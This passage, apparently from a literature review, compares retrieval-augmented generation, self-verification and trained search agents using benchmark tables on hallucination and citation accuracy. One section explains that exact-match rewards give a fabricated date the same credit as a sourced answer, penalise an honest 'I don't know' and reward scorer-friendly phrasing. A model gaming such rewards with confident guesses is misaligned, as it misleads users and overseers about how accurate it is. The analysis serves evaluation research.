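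| Questions answered with the draft in view | 60.8 | 12.8 |
| Questions answered separately | 63.7 | 11.7 |
| Questions answered separately, then compared with the draft | 71.4 | 12.3 |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of the number of supported and unsupported facts in the average biography. Unsupported facts fell by about half, from about 7.3 to 3.5, while supported facts fell only slightly, from about 9.3 to 8.8.

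The trade-off was worse for lists drawn from Wikidata. Precision rose from 17% to 36%, and the average number of wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68. But the average number of right names also fell by more than a third, from 0.59 to 0.38.

Questioning works because a model can often answer a separate question correctly about a fact it got wrong in its draft. Only about 17% of the names in those lists were right, but the model answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. Open questions such as "Where was she born?" worked better than yes-or-no questions, because models tended to answer yes whether or not the fact was right. Varshney and colleagues did use yes-or-no questions, but their model also had search results that could contradict a wrong fact.

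A model cannot correct a mistake in its draft if it makes the same mistake when asked directly. PerplexityAI, which searches the web, still did better on very rare facts. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, likewise writes that when a model is sampled repeatedly, "agreement alone supplies no independent witness". *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore adds retrieval to the method, as Dhuliawala and colleagues had suggested. Retrieval supplies independent evidence, but if the same model reads that evidence, the model can still misinterpret it.

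### When the search finds no support

Suppose a draft about Versus correctly says that Gianni Versace founded it, that he launched it in 1989, and that a gunman later shot him in Miami. The search returns passages that support the first and third claims but don't give the launch year.

| What the system does | Claims with support | Precision | True facts left in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the draft alone | 2 of 3 | 67% | 3 |
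| Deletes the launch year | 2 of 2 | 100% | 2 |
| Searches again and finds the year | 3 of 3 | 100% | 3 |

Deleting a year that the retrieved passages don't support can give an answer a perfect score, but the reader learns less if the year was correct. The passages alone don't show whether the deletion removed an error or a correct fact, because missing evidence does not prove a claim false. The sentence that would settle the question may be on a page the retriever missed or outside the snippet it returned. Mishra and colleagues note that the retriever limits what any such check can correct. They also warn that a model may attach an irrelevant source to a claim just because the format requires a citation.

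Some systems treat claims that a source contradicts differently from claims it doesn't address. *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (2026) describes a system that rewrites contradicted claims but leaves alone those the cited passage doesn't address. The system in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025), which follows RARR's design, also edits a claim only when evidence conflicts with it. This avoids changing true claims just because the retrieved evidence doesn't address them, but it leaves unsupported false claims in place too.

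Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared ways to treat unsupported claims. They used 916 answers that a detector had flagged in RAGTruth, a collection in which people have marked the unsupported passages. They checked each claim against the source supplied with it, without searching further. The last column gives Llama 3.1 70B's verdicts.

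| Treatment of unsupported claims | Claims kept | Answers still judged to contain a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Replace with source text, or delete | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite, or else replace or delete | 79.3% | 70.5% |

Deletion removed the most hallucinations but also the most text. For example, the source for the claim "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison" supported only the possible 15-year prison term. Deleting the claim lost that supported detail, while rewriting it kept "She could face 15 years in prison." But retained text is not always useful. In a restaurant description, the replacement method swapped a claim about the ambience for a source sentence about the menu.

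The checker also flagged far too many claims. Of the flagged claims that the researchers could match to the human markings, only 40% overlapped a passage that people had marked as unsupported. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the answers that people had marked as clean. The judges were little better, since Llama reported hallucinations in 78.4% of those clean answers before any editing. The treatments ranked in the same order under two other judges, so the ranking is more believable than the percentages.

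### Counting false corrections as well as successful ones

A check is worthwhile only if it repairs more than it damages. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, work out where the balance lies. Let *m* be the share of required facts that the draft gets wrong or omits, *f* the share of those that the check recovers, and *d* the share of correct facts that it damages. The expected change in the share of correct facts is

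$$G = mf - (1-m)d$$

which is positive when

$$m > \frac{d}{f+d}$$

A better draft contains more correct facts that a check can wrongly change, so a check that makes a weak model's answers more accurate can make a strong model's answers less accurate.

The researchers measured these rates on three sets of financial questions with three open-weight models. The draft and the check used the same supplied documents, so the results show what checking adds once a model has its evidence. The researchers adapted Chain-of-Verification to read those documents too. The average gain below is calculated from the scores for all nine combinations of model and question set.

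| Check | Missed facts recovered | Correct facts damaged | Average gain in accuracy | Extra tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general check | 8.1% | 6.7% | 0.0 points | 3,417 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 11.7% | 4.8% | 1.5 points | 11,960 |
| RARR | 13.8% | 2.4% | 3.1 points | 8,240 |
| Calibrated Answer Repair | 14.6% | 2.1% | 3.8 points | 5,343 |

Simply asking a model to check and revise its answer did not reduce factual errors on average. One draft had two figures from a company filing in the wrong columns. The check found both figures in the filing but did not detect the swap.

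At the rates in the first row, a general check raises the share of correct facts only if more than 45% of the draft's facts are wrong or missing. For RARR, the threshold is about 15%. If 20% are wrong or missing, the general check would lower the share of correct facts by 3.7 points, and RARR would raise it by less than one point. These figures are rough because the rates are averages and will differ for other models and documents.

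Guo and colleagues' method, Calibrated Answer Repair, first estimates how much of the draft is wrong and leaves it unchanged if repair is unlikely to help. Otherwise, it specifies which relation the model should check and where, and restricts the edit to that part of the answer. Letting the model rewrite freely instead lowered accuracy on one test set from 35.6% to 27.4%, a drop of 11 questions out of 135. Accuracy also fell on a second, larger test set.

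*RagHarnessDebugger* (Dechtiar, Katz and colleagues, 2026) measured the same trade-off inside a retrieval loop. The system judges statements about non-disclosure agreements. After a first answer, it looks for passages that the initial search missed, tries adding or removing evidence, and then keeps or changes the answer. The first version corrected 20.9% of the initially wrong answers and made 5.3% of the initially right ones wrong. Accuracy did not change, as the formula predicts when about a fifth of the initial answers are wrong.

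After tracing the system's decisions, the researchers made it more cautious. The revised version corrected 9.5% of wrong answers and made 0.9% of right answers wrong. With a fifth of the initial answers wrong, those rates imply an accuracy gain of about 1.2 percentage points, even though the system made less than half as many successful corrections as before. On a separate set of contracts, the share of right answers it made wrong fell from 4.4% to 1.2%.

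## Models that run their own searches

Search agents decide when to search, what to search for and what to check. In most of the loops described so far, a designer wrote the rules for these decisions. Self-RAG let the model make some of them, but the system still assembled the query and overrode many of the model's decisions not to search. Early search agents learned to make all of these decisions from examples in a prompt, and later ones learned through training.

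### From worked examples to searching mid-thought

*ReAct* (2022) set the pattern. An agent ordinarily chooses from a fixed set of actions *A*, such as running a search or opening a page. ReAct adds free text to that set:

$$\hat{A} = A \cup \mathcal{L}$$

In ReAct, the model can write a thought between searches, such as "I still need to find out how Gianni Versace died". The thought has no effect outside the model, but it stays in the context and influences the next action. The model learns to do this from a few examples in its prompt, in which people wrote down their thoughts alongside their actions. ReAct reports that prompting alone supported this behaviour only to a limited degree, and suggests reinforcement learning as a next step.

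Reasoning models write long thoughts without any such examples. *Search-o1* (2025) lets a model of this kind search in the middle of one:

1. The model reasons until it needs a fact, then writes a query between two special markers.
2. The system pauses the model and runs the search.
3. A separate step, called Reason-in-Documents, reads the results and condenses them to what the reasoning needs.
4. The condensed text goes into the chain of reasoning, and the model continues.

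*Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025) describes Search-o1 as a remedy for gaps in knowledge that appear during reasoning. On the Versus question, the model would receive a sentence or two about the shooting instead of the whole biography. This keeps long pages from disrupting the reasoning, but if the summary is wrong, the model can't check it against the original page.

*Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (2025) writes out the general form of such a loop. At step *k* the model reads its context and produces some reasoning *t_k* and an action *a_k*. The action "answer" ends the loop. Otherwise the context changes as follows:

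$$\text{ctx}_{k+1} = \begin{cases} \text{ctx}_k + \langle t_k, a_k\rangle + \text{info}_k & \text{if } a_k \text{ is a search} \\ a_k & \text{if } a_k \text{ is a summary} \end{cases}$$

Here info_k stands for the search results. A search adds to the history, while a summary replaces all of it, so a model with a small context can continue. The model's choice of *a_k* determines when to search, what to search for and when to stop, which earlier systems handled with separate components.

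### What reinforcement learning rewards

*Search-R1* (2025) trains a model to decide well when to search. The model reasons, writes queries between markers, reads the results and can search repeatedly before answering. *ReSearch* (2025), a similar system from the same month, trains the model only on the outcome of each attempt, with no examples of good reasoning to imitate.

In its simplest form, the reward compares the model's final answer *â* with the reference answer *a*:

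$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{a} \text{ matches } a \text{ after normalisation} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

ReSearch uses a training algorithm called GRPO, which has the model attempt the same question several times and compares the rewards. Each attempt *i* gets an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

Training then makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of the others less likely. Here are four invented attempts at the Versus question, where the reference answer is "shot".

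| What the model does | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the founder, then finds his biography | Shot | 1 | +1 |
| Writes that Versace founded Versus in 1979, then recalls his death from memory | Shot | 1 | +1 |
| Finds both pages and reads them correctly | Gunshot wounds | 0 | −1 |
| Finds only the page on Versus and admits it | I don't know | 0 | −1 |

The second attempt contains a false date and cites no sources, yet it receives the same reward as the first. The fourth is honest but loses as much reward as a made-up cause of death would. Kalai and colleagues found the same incentive to guess in ordinary tests, but here it directly affects the model's training.

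The reward favours good searching indirectly, because attempts that find the right page are more likely to end in the right answer. But a false or unsupported statement lowers the reward only when it changes the final answer. A model trained this way could therefore become much more accurate on short questions without making fewer false or unsupported statements in the text it writes before the answer.

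A single reward also hides the cause of a mistake. Chen, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Searcher*, point out that if the model plans well but then searches badly, a zero reward discourages the good plan along with the bad search. They therefore train the two skills separately. One model splits the question into sub-questions, and its reward depends on how well they match a split written by a person:

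$$R_{\text{plan}} = \frac{2\,|M|}{|S_{\text{gen}}| + |S_{\text{gold}}|}$$

*S_gen* is the model's list of sub-questions, *S_gold* is the reference list, and *M* is the set of pairs that are close enough in meaning. For the Versus question, the reference list would be "Who founded Versus?" and "How did that person die?" A plan with both questions plus an unnecessary "When did Versus open?" would score 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.8. The model that carries out the searches learns by imitating 14,604 filtered examples.

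*RE-Searcher* (2025) describes StepSearch, another solution to the same problem, which keeps reinforcement learning but adds a reward at each search step. Chen and colleagues' plan reward better guides the model on what to look up, but it does not measure whether the model's statements follow from the search results.

### Trained and untrained agents against one search

Search-R1 raised average scores over RAG baselines by 41% with one model and 20% with another. These are relative gains, so a 41% gain would raise a score of 20 to about 28. Chen and colleagues compared Search-R1 with several other methods using Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model. Their scores are exact-match percentages.

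| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single retrieval | 29.9 | 23.5 | 5.8 | 20.8 | 20.0 |
| IRCoT | 13.3 | 14.9 | 7.2 | 22.4 | 14.5 |
| Search-o1 | 18.7 | 17.6 | 5.8 | 29.6 | 17.9 |
| Search-R1 | 37.0 | 41.4 | 14.6 | 36.8 | 32.4 |
| APEX-Searcher | 40.2 | 54.0 | 16.4 | 40.0 | 37.6 |

The two loops that rely on prompting, IRCoT and Search-o1, did worse on average than a single search. IRCoT had clearly beaten a single search when used with GPT-3 and with DeepSeek-R1, so a small model may be bad at running a loop it hasn't been trained to run. Chen and colleagues' own system fits this explanation. On the 3B version of the model, it averaged 13.4 before training and 33.5 afterwards, compared with 15.2 for a single search. Search-R1 gained much less at that size and beat the single search by only 2.2 points.

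Some of the difference probably comes from wording. Without any search, the 7B model scored 18.3 on HotpotQA when it answered directly and 9.2 when it reasoned first. The drop is more likely due to answers phrased in ways that exact match rejects than to lost knowledge. A model rewarded for matching reference answers learns to phrase its answers the same way, which raises its score without making it more truthful. The comparison also lacks a single-retrieval model trained on the same questions, so it can't show how much of Search-R1's lead comes from searching more than once.

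### A fixed pipeline against an agent

Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, asked whether an agent is worth having when the alternative is a well-built pipeline with one search. Their pipeline has four parts:

1. A router compares the user's query with examples and decides whether it needs a search at all.
2. A language model writes a passage that might answer the query, and the system searches with that passage, as in HyDE.
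3. The retriever returns 20 documents.
4. A small model reorders them, and the best ones go to the language model that writes the answer.

The agent can only search or answer. It can reword its query and search again, and it took at most three turns. The tests used financial questions (FiQA), Natural Questions, claims to verify against Wikipedia (FEVER) and requests for earlier forum posts about English grammar (CQADupStack). NDCG@10 measures how well the first ten results are ranked, and a perfect score is 100.

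| What the test measures | Score | Fixed pipeline | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to search, finance | F1 | 95.7 | 98.8 |
| Whether to search, grammar | F1 | 96.6 | 99.8 |
| Whether to search, FEVER | F1 | 87.9 | 64.6 |
| Results after rewording the query, all four datasets | NDCG@10 | 52.8 | 55.6 |
| Results after reordering or searching again, finance and grammar | NDCG@10 | 49.5 | 43.9 |
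| Financial answers judged correct and complete, Qwen3 32B | Per cent | 95.5 | 91.8 |

The agent was better at wording queries, probably because it could decide case by case how to change them. It was also good at recognising off-topic queries when the subject was narrow. It did badly on FEVER, apparently because it searched too little, although Ferrazzi and colleagues say it often searched when it shouldn't have. By their figures, it searched for only 49.3% of the claims that needed evidence, and the F1 score implies that it searched for about 3% of the off-topic queries. It must have been ready to judge about half of the claims from memory, although its prompt warned that its knowledge might be out of date.

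The agent could search repeatedly but did so for only about 10% of queries, and on average 53% of the documents from a repeat search were ones it had already retrieved. Reordering the results of a single search helped far more than searching again. Ferrazzi and colleagues suggest adding a reordering step to the agent.

The pipeline also led on financial answers with the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3, by about three points. Only the 0.6B version did better as an agent, scoring 58.4% against 51.4% with the pipeline. But another language model judged the answers, without a reference answer. The pipeline's prompt also included an instruction to avoid inventing data and to say only what could be derived from the documents or general knowledge, while the agent's answering prompt did not. This difference alone might explain a gap of three or four points.

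With Qwen3 32B on the financial questions, the agent took an average of 93.8 seconds per question, compared with 62.6 for the pipeline, and processed 4,766 input tokens, compared with 1,743. Across five models, the agent processed 2.7 times as many input tokens as the pipeline on financial questions and 3.6 times as many on grammar requests.

These tasks give a search loop little opportunity to improve answers. Natural Questions and FEVER average 1.2 relevant documents per query, and none of the four datasets was built around multi-hop questions. The results are a good argument against using an agent for routine lookups, but they provide little evidence about questions like the one on Versus.

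### HalluHard: reading the sources that models cite

Unlike these experiments, *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) counts false or unsupported statements. It uses 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. One legal question asks whether a court can admit testimony about a defendant's travel plans. One coding question asks for five Scala libraries that implement a gossip protocol, a way for computers in a network to share updates. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000.

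Each conversation has three turns. After the first and second answers, another language model plays the user and writes a follow-up question. Every question instructs the model under test to cite sources for its factual claims, and a judge then checks them:

1. It extracts individual claims together with their citations. The researchers sampled five claims from each answer.
2. It searches the web for each claim, up to five times, and stops when it has enough evidence.
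3. It opens the most promising sources in full, including PDFs, and selects the relevant passages.
4. It decides whether the cited source exists as described, and whether it supports the claim.

A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails on either point, and the hallucination rate is the share of verifiable claims that fail. Coding answers rarely cite anything, so the judge instead flags a whole answer if it contains at least one invented package, import or function call.

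To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 conversations in each field except coding, which gives up to 1,500 claims per model per field. The table shows hallucination rates for the two models they tested both with and without web search.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
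| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average error rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by 29% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Nearly all of Opus's improvement came from research and medical questions.

The error rate rose with search in two cases, GPT-5.2-thinking on legal questions and Opus on coding, but both increases are small enough to be chance. Changing how much GPT-5.2 reasoned moved its legal error rate between 25.7% and 33.5% with no steady trend, so a 2.1-point increase with search is weak evidence that search made its answers worse. The safer conclusion is that search didn't help in either case.

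### Real sources, unsupported details

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also reported failures of reference grounding and content grounding separately.

| Model | Reference failures | Content failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

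With search, both models mostly cited real papers, but about half of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims still attributed something to those papers that they didn't support. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation is correct, but the cited paper says its reference answers should not change over time.

One cause is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found, although the judge could. A model may therefore have seen only a title and a snippet and filled in the rest. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often than Opus, which relied more on encyclopaedia-style pages. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains the difference between the two models. If so, Opus did better partly because it chose sources it could read.

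GPT-5-thinking with web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, which leaves almost no room for improvement because about 3% of the reference answers are probably wrong. Each SimpleQA question needs only one short fact, so little work remains once a search finds the right page. HalluHard asks for explanations with many specific claims, each tied to a source, and a system that is nearly perfect on SimpleQA can still get a third of these claims wrong.

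Without search, a model has to produce citations from memory, and the test counts a true claim with a faulty citation as a hallucination. The 60.0% for Opus therefore covers both false claims and true claims with faulty citations, and some of the improvement with search comes from having links to cite. The judge is also less reliable on content than on references. On about 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators 97.0% of the time on references and 87.9% on content. The two annotators agreed with each other on content 92.5% of the time.

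Sampling five claims per answer keeps long answers from dominating the results, but a model can still lower its hallucination rate by making safer claims. Both models also date from late 2025, and their successors may do better, since newer and larger models generally hallucinated less within the families that Fan and colleagues tested.

HalluHard's main limitation as evidence on repeated retrieval is that it compares search only with no search. It uses each provider's search tool with default settings and does not test a version limited to one search. The results show that models that run their own searches still make many unsupported claims, but not whether a second or third search removed any.

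In the fields that require citations, hallucination rates tended to rise over the three turns, which a single-question test would not show. Depending on the model, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer appeared again later. The model's earlier answers are part of its context, and having a search tool does not by itself make the model check them.

### Google's AI Overviews

HalluHard's questions are deliberately difficult, while *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) studied everyday searches. AI Overviews are the summaries that Google's Gemini model writes above the search results. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, the researchers entered 55,393 trending queries, about half of them on sport, and got an overview for 13.7%. They split the overviews into 98,020 claims and had a language model check each one against the text of the cited pages.

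| Result of the check | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% |
| Supported in broader or vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| The cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |

The last three rows add up to 11.0%, or about one claim in nine. In one case, an overview stated that Artemis II orbits the Moon, but according to the cited text, the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit.

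The true figure may well be lower. The researchers could not collect text from social media and video sites, which the overviews often cited. If those pages supported every doubtful claim they might have supported, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts had also often changed by the time the researchers collected the cited pages, so correct temperatures counted as errors. But the check was lenient in that a claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it. HalluHard ties each claim to its own citation, so its rates are not comparable with this one.

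Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of a cited site had little relation to how accurately the overviews represented it. This matches HalluHard, where models found real papers and then misreported them.

The study measures how often Google's AI Overviews, a very widely used product, make claims that their sources don't support. It can't show whether repeated searches change that rate, because Google does not publish how many searches go into an overview, and there is no version with one search or none to compare it with.

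### Long research reports

Research agents may run dozens of searches and then write several pages with citations, so even a low error rate leaves many errors. If an agent made unsupported claims at the same rate as AI Overviews, about 11%, a report with 200 claims would contain about 22 of them.

The average overview has 13 claims. If each independently had an 11% chance of lacking support, only about 22% of overviews would have no unsupported claims, but the actual figure was 41.9%. The errors are therefore clustered in fewer overviews than chance would produce. A long report might likewise have its errors concentrated in a few badly sourced passages, which would give a reader a place to start checking.

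That is an extrapolation from short summaries, and none of the measurements above covers reports of this length. HalluHard's research questions come closest because they ask for detailed, cited explanations of scientific work. The rates with search on those questions were 29.6% and 52.6%. Earlier evaluations of models with web access, cited by Xu and colleagues, found that 50% to 90% of statements lacked full support from their sources. A proper test would involve sampling claims from every part of a report and reading the cited pages in full. The same model would also need to write a second report from a single search, so that evaluators could tell whether the extra searches improved accuracy or only added length.

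## FLARE and Self-RAG under the same conditions

FLARE and Self-RAG both decide sentence by sentence whether to search. FLARE is a procedure for running an existing model, while Self-RAG is a specially trained model, and most of their practical differences follow from that.

| | FLARE | Self-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Training | None | Fine-tuning on about 146,000 annotated examples |
| Token probabilities | Needed for every word of the draft | Needed for the reflection tokens and candidate sentences |
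| Trigger | Any token in the draft has a probability below θ | "Yes" takes a large enough share of the retrieve token's probability |
| Query | The draft without its doubtful words, or questions about them | The user's question and the previous sentence |
| Use of passages | The model reads them together and rewrites the sentence | The model writes one candidate sentence per passage |
| Self-checking | None after the rewrite | Grades for relevance, support and usefulness |
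| Citations | None built in | Each sentence written from a passage cites it |

The original FLARE and Self-RAG scores don't show which method is better. The FLARE experiments used GPT-3.5, mostly with a word-matching retriever, and focused on multi-hop questions and long answers. The Self-RAG experiments used Llama 2 and a dense retriever, mostly on short factual questions and biographies. Both included ASQA, but GPT-3.5 scored higher on it without retrieval than Self-RAG 7B did with retrieved passages, so any difference between the two methods' scores would mostly reflect the models.

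### FLARE's row in the FlashRAG results

*FlashRAG* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolkit with 16 RAG methods and compares them under shared settings. Most methods used Llama 3 8B Instruct and the dense retriever E5, which returned five Wikipedia passages per search. Self-RAG used its own Llama 2 7B model. WebQuestions is another set of short factual questions.

| Method | Natural Questions (EM) | TriviaQA (EM) | WebQuestions (EM) | PopQA (F1) | HotpotQA (F1) | 2Wiki-MultihopQA (F1) |
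|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 22.6 | 55.7 | 18.8 | 21.7 | 28.4 | 33.9 |
| Single retrieval | 35.1 | 58.8 | 15.7 | 36.7 | 35.3 | 21.0 |
| FLARE | 22.5 | 55.8 | 20.2 | 20.7 | 28.0 | 33.9 |
| Self-RAG | 36.4 | 38.2 | 21.9 | 32.7 | 29.6 | 25.1 |
| ITER-RETGEN | 36.8 | 60.1 | 18.2 | 37.9 | 38.3 | 21.6 |

Jin and colleagues write that FLARE and ITER-RETGEN roughly match or fall slightly below single retrieval on simple questions, and improve on it substantially on multi-hop sets such as HotpotQA. That is a fair description of ITER-RETGEN but not of FLARE, which scores 12.6 points below single retrieval on Natural Questions and 7.3 below it on HotpotQA. FLARE does beat single retrieval on 2WikiMultihopQA, but its score there is exactly what the model gets with no search.

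FLARE scores within 1.5 points of no search on all six sets, which is odd. As Jiang and colleagues designed it, FLARE first searches on the user's question and writes the first sentence from the results. The shared prompt here asked for only the answer, with a limit of 32 tokens. An answer that short fits in the first sentence, so FLARE should have behaved like single retrieval. The most likely explanation is that this version skipped the opening search, drafted the answer from memory and usually kept it, but it is hard to be sure because the published settings don't give a threshold for FLARE.

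Fang, Meng and Macdonald (2025), in *KiRAG*, ran a more informative test with FlashRAG's code for FLARE and IRCoT. They gave the top three passages each method retrieved to the same Llama 3 reader, which wrote all the answers. The scores measure exact match.

| Source of the passages | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | 2Wiki-MultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single retrieval | 35.9 | 34.5 | 14.8 | 9.1 | 15.2 |
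| FLARE | 31.2 | 35.6 | 26.4 | 13.1 | 24.0 |
| IRCoT | 37.3 | 42.4 | 25.1 | 15.8 | 21.6 |

These results look much more like the pattern Jin and colleagues describe. FLARE's passages made answers worse on Natural Questions and better on every multi-hop set. The gain on 2WikiMultihopQA is 11.6 points over 12,576 questions, which is far too large to be due to chance. FLARE's original gain there was, by coincidence, the same size. The reader model received three passages in every case, so FLARE's gains did not come from giving it more text.

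The gain on HotpotQA is only one point, and FLARE's top three passages included fewer of the needed pages (54.8%, against 65.5% for single retrieval). IRCoT, which has no uncertainty trigger, did clearly better than FLARE on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. These results are decent evidence for searching again on multi-hop questions, but not much evidence for FLARE's way of doing it.

### One experiment in two papers

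Xie and Sun (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination on Hallucination in RAG via Ensemble Voting*, also list FLARE and Self-RAG among their baselines. Their method, VOTE-RAG, has several copies of a model write search queries and then vote on the answer. The experiments again used FlashRAG's code, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, three passages per search and 500 random questions from each set. The table gives exact match scores.

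| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | 2Wiki-MultihopQA | HotpotQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 17.4 | 56.6 | 19.2 | 8.6 | 16.8 | 63.2 |
| Single retrieval | 38.2 | 60.8 | 37.6 | 14.8 | 25.8 | 62.6 |
| FLARE | 19.4 | 53.6 | 21.6 | 9.2 | 16.6 | 42.8 |
| Self-RAG | 44.0 | 46.4 | 22.0 | 13.0 | 14.8 | 0.4 |

The first row comes from *Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), and Xie and Sun do not report it. In that paper, two copies of a model debate the search results and then the answer, while a third acts as judge. The two papers share seven methods, and all 77 scores for those methods match to the second decimal place, including those for the debate method, which Xie and Sun describe as their own reimplementation.

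A new random sample of 500 questions would almost certainly have changed some of those figures, so the baseline scores appear to come from the earlier paper. A review of this literature should count them as one experiment.

The missing row also changes what the FLARE scores mean. On Natural Questions, the same model scored 17.4 with no search and 19.4 with FLARE, so FLARE's searches do not seem to have done serious damage, even though its score is well below that of single retrieval. FLARE stays within three points of no search on every set except StrategyQA. As in the FlashRAG results, the model seems to have answered mostly from memory.

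Self-RAG has the best score in the table on Natural Questions, with 29 more correct answers than single retrieval, and the worst on HotpotQA. Its training data included Natural Questions, so it was trained on both the questions and the style of the reference answers. On PopQA, which has no training set, Self-RAG scores 15.6 points below single retrieval.

Self-RAG scored 0.4% on StrategyQA, which is two correct answers out of 500. Every StrategyQA answer is yes or no, so random guessing would get about half of them right, and ignorance can't explain a score this low. The scoring software looked for a yes or no in each output, and Self-RAG's outputs presumably didn't contain one in a form that it recognised. Hu and colleagues say that Self-RAG is not well suited to yes-or-no questions, but it scored 72.4% on true-or-false health claims in other tests, so it can give a one-word verdict under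 a suitable prompt. FLARE's 42.8% is also below chance, which suggests that the software failed to read some of its answers too.

According to the caption of the debate paper's main table, all methods ran under the same settings. The paper's appendix calls the conditions only "partially unified": Self-RAG used its released Llama 2 7B model, and the baselines kept key settings from their original papers, including worked examples in the prompt.

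### The same answers under four measures

The effect of answer format is easiest to see where researchers scored the same answers in several ways. Aghajani Asl and colleagues did this for Self-RAG when they tested FAIR-RAG. They used 1,000 questions per set. Single retrieval used Llama 3 8B Instruct, and Self-RAG again used Llama 2 7B. Each cell gives the score for single retrieval first and Self-RAG second.

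| Measure | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 23.8 / 17.4 | 8.6 / 12.3 | 57.0 / 38.5 |
| Token F1 | 34.2 / 29.9 | 18.0 / 25.1 | 66.7 / 54.0 |
| Answer inclusion | 32.8 / 32.1 | 28.2 / 33.3 | 67.5 / 63.9 |
| Judged correct by a language model | 59.8 / 62.6 | 36.9 / 46.6 | 79.5 / 77.4 |

On TriviaQA, Self-RAG trails by 18.5 points on exact match and by 3.6 on answer inclusion. Its inclusion score of 63.9 is close to the 66.4 in the original Self-RAG experiments, which used the same kind of measure. The released model therefore works about as well as it did in 2023, and exact match penalises it for adding words around the answer.

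The language-model judge rates Self-RAG more favourably, but it also seems to accept too many wrong answers. It accepted 50.3% of ReAct's HotpotQA answers, although only 9.6% contained the reference answer. Correct answers in different words will explain some of that gap, but surely not all of it. On answer inclusion, which is probably the better measure here, Self-RAG matches single retrieval on HotpotQA, beats it by five points on 2WikiMultihopQA and loses by less than four on TriviaQA, while using an older and slightly smaller model.

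Format and set-up can change scores by more than any difference between methods. On HotpotQA, Hu and colleagues report an exact match score of 14.8 for Self-RAG 7B, Aghajani Asl and colleagues report 17.4, and the Open-RAG paper reports 40.2 for what should be the same model. The model probably read different passages in the last case, but a reader who saw only one of these figures would be badly misled about how good Self-RAG is.

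### RAGLAB: the same base model for both

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *RAGLAB*, criticised FlashRAG for not giving every method the same underlying model. They retrained Self-RAG on the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, using Self-RAG's original training data. They then removed the special tokens from that data and trained a second Llama 3 model of each size for the other methods. This gives Self-RAG a newer base model and lets FLARE benefit from the same training examples.

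All methods searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with the ColBERT retriever. Zhang and colleagues tested up to 500 questions per set and kept the thresholds from the original papers. They ran Self-RAG in three ways: with a search every time, with the model's own retrieval trigger, and with no search. The table below shows the first two. FLARE appears in their tables as "Active RAG".

The first four columns below give accuracy. The ASQA column measures how many of the reference answers the text contains, and the last column gives FActScore for biographies.

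| Method | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2Wiki-MultihopQA | StrategyQA | ASQA | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 3 8B* | | | | | | |
| No search | 25.6 | 20.6 | 24.8 | 56.4 | 25.4 | 55.1 |
| Single retrieval | 38.8 | 28.2 | 18.0 | 58.2 | 23.8 | 83.7 |
| FLARE | 34.6 | 28.8 | 16.0 | 56.8 | 23.5 | 82.7 |
| Self-RAG, always searching | 38.0 | 23.0 | 18.6 | 48.0 | 32.3 | 70.6 |
| Self-RAG, with its trigger | 35.6 | 21.0 | 20.4 | 46.4 | 23.6 | 67.0 |
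| *Llama 3 70B* | | | | | | |
| No search | 25.6 | 27.8 | 28.2 | 70.6 | 32.0 | 70.5 |
| Single retrieval | 39.6 | 33.8 | 28.2 | 63.6 | 27.6 | 84.8 |
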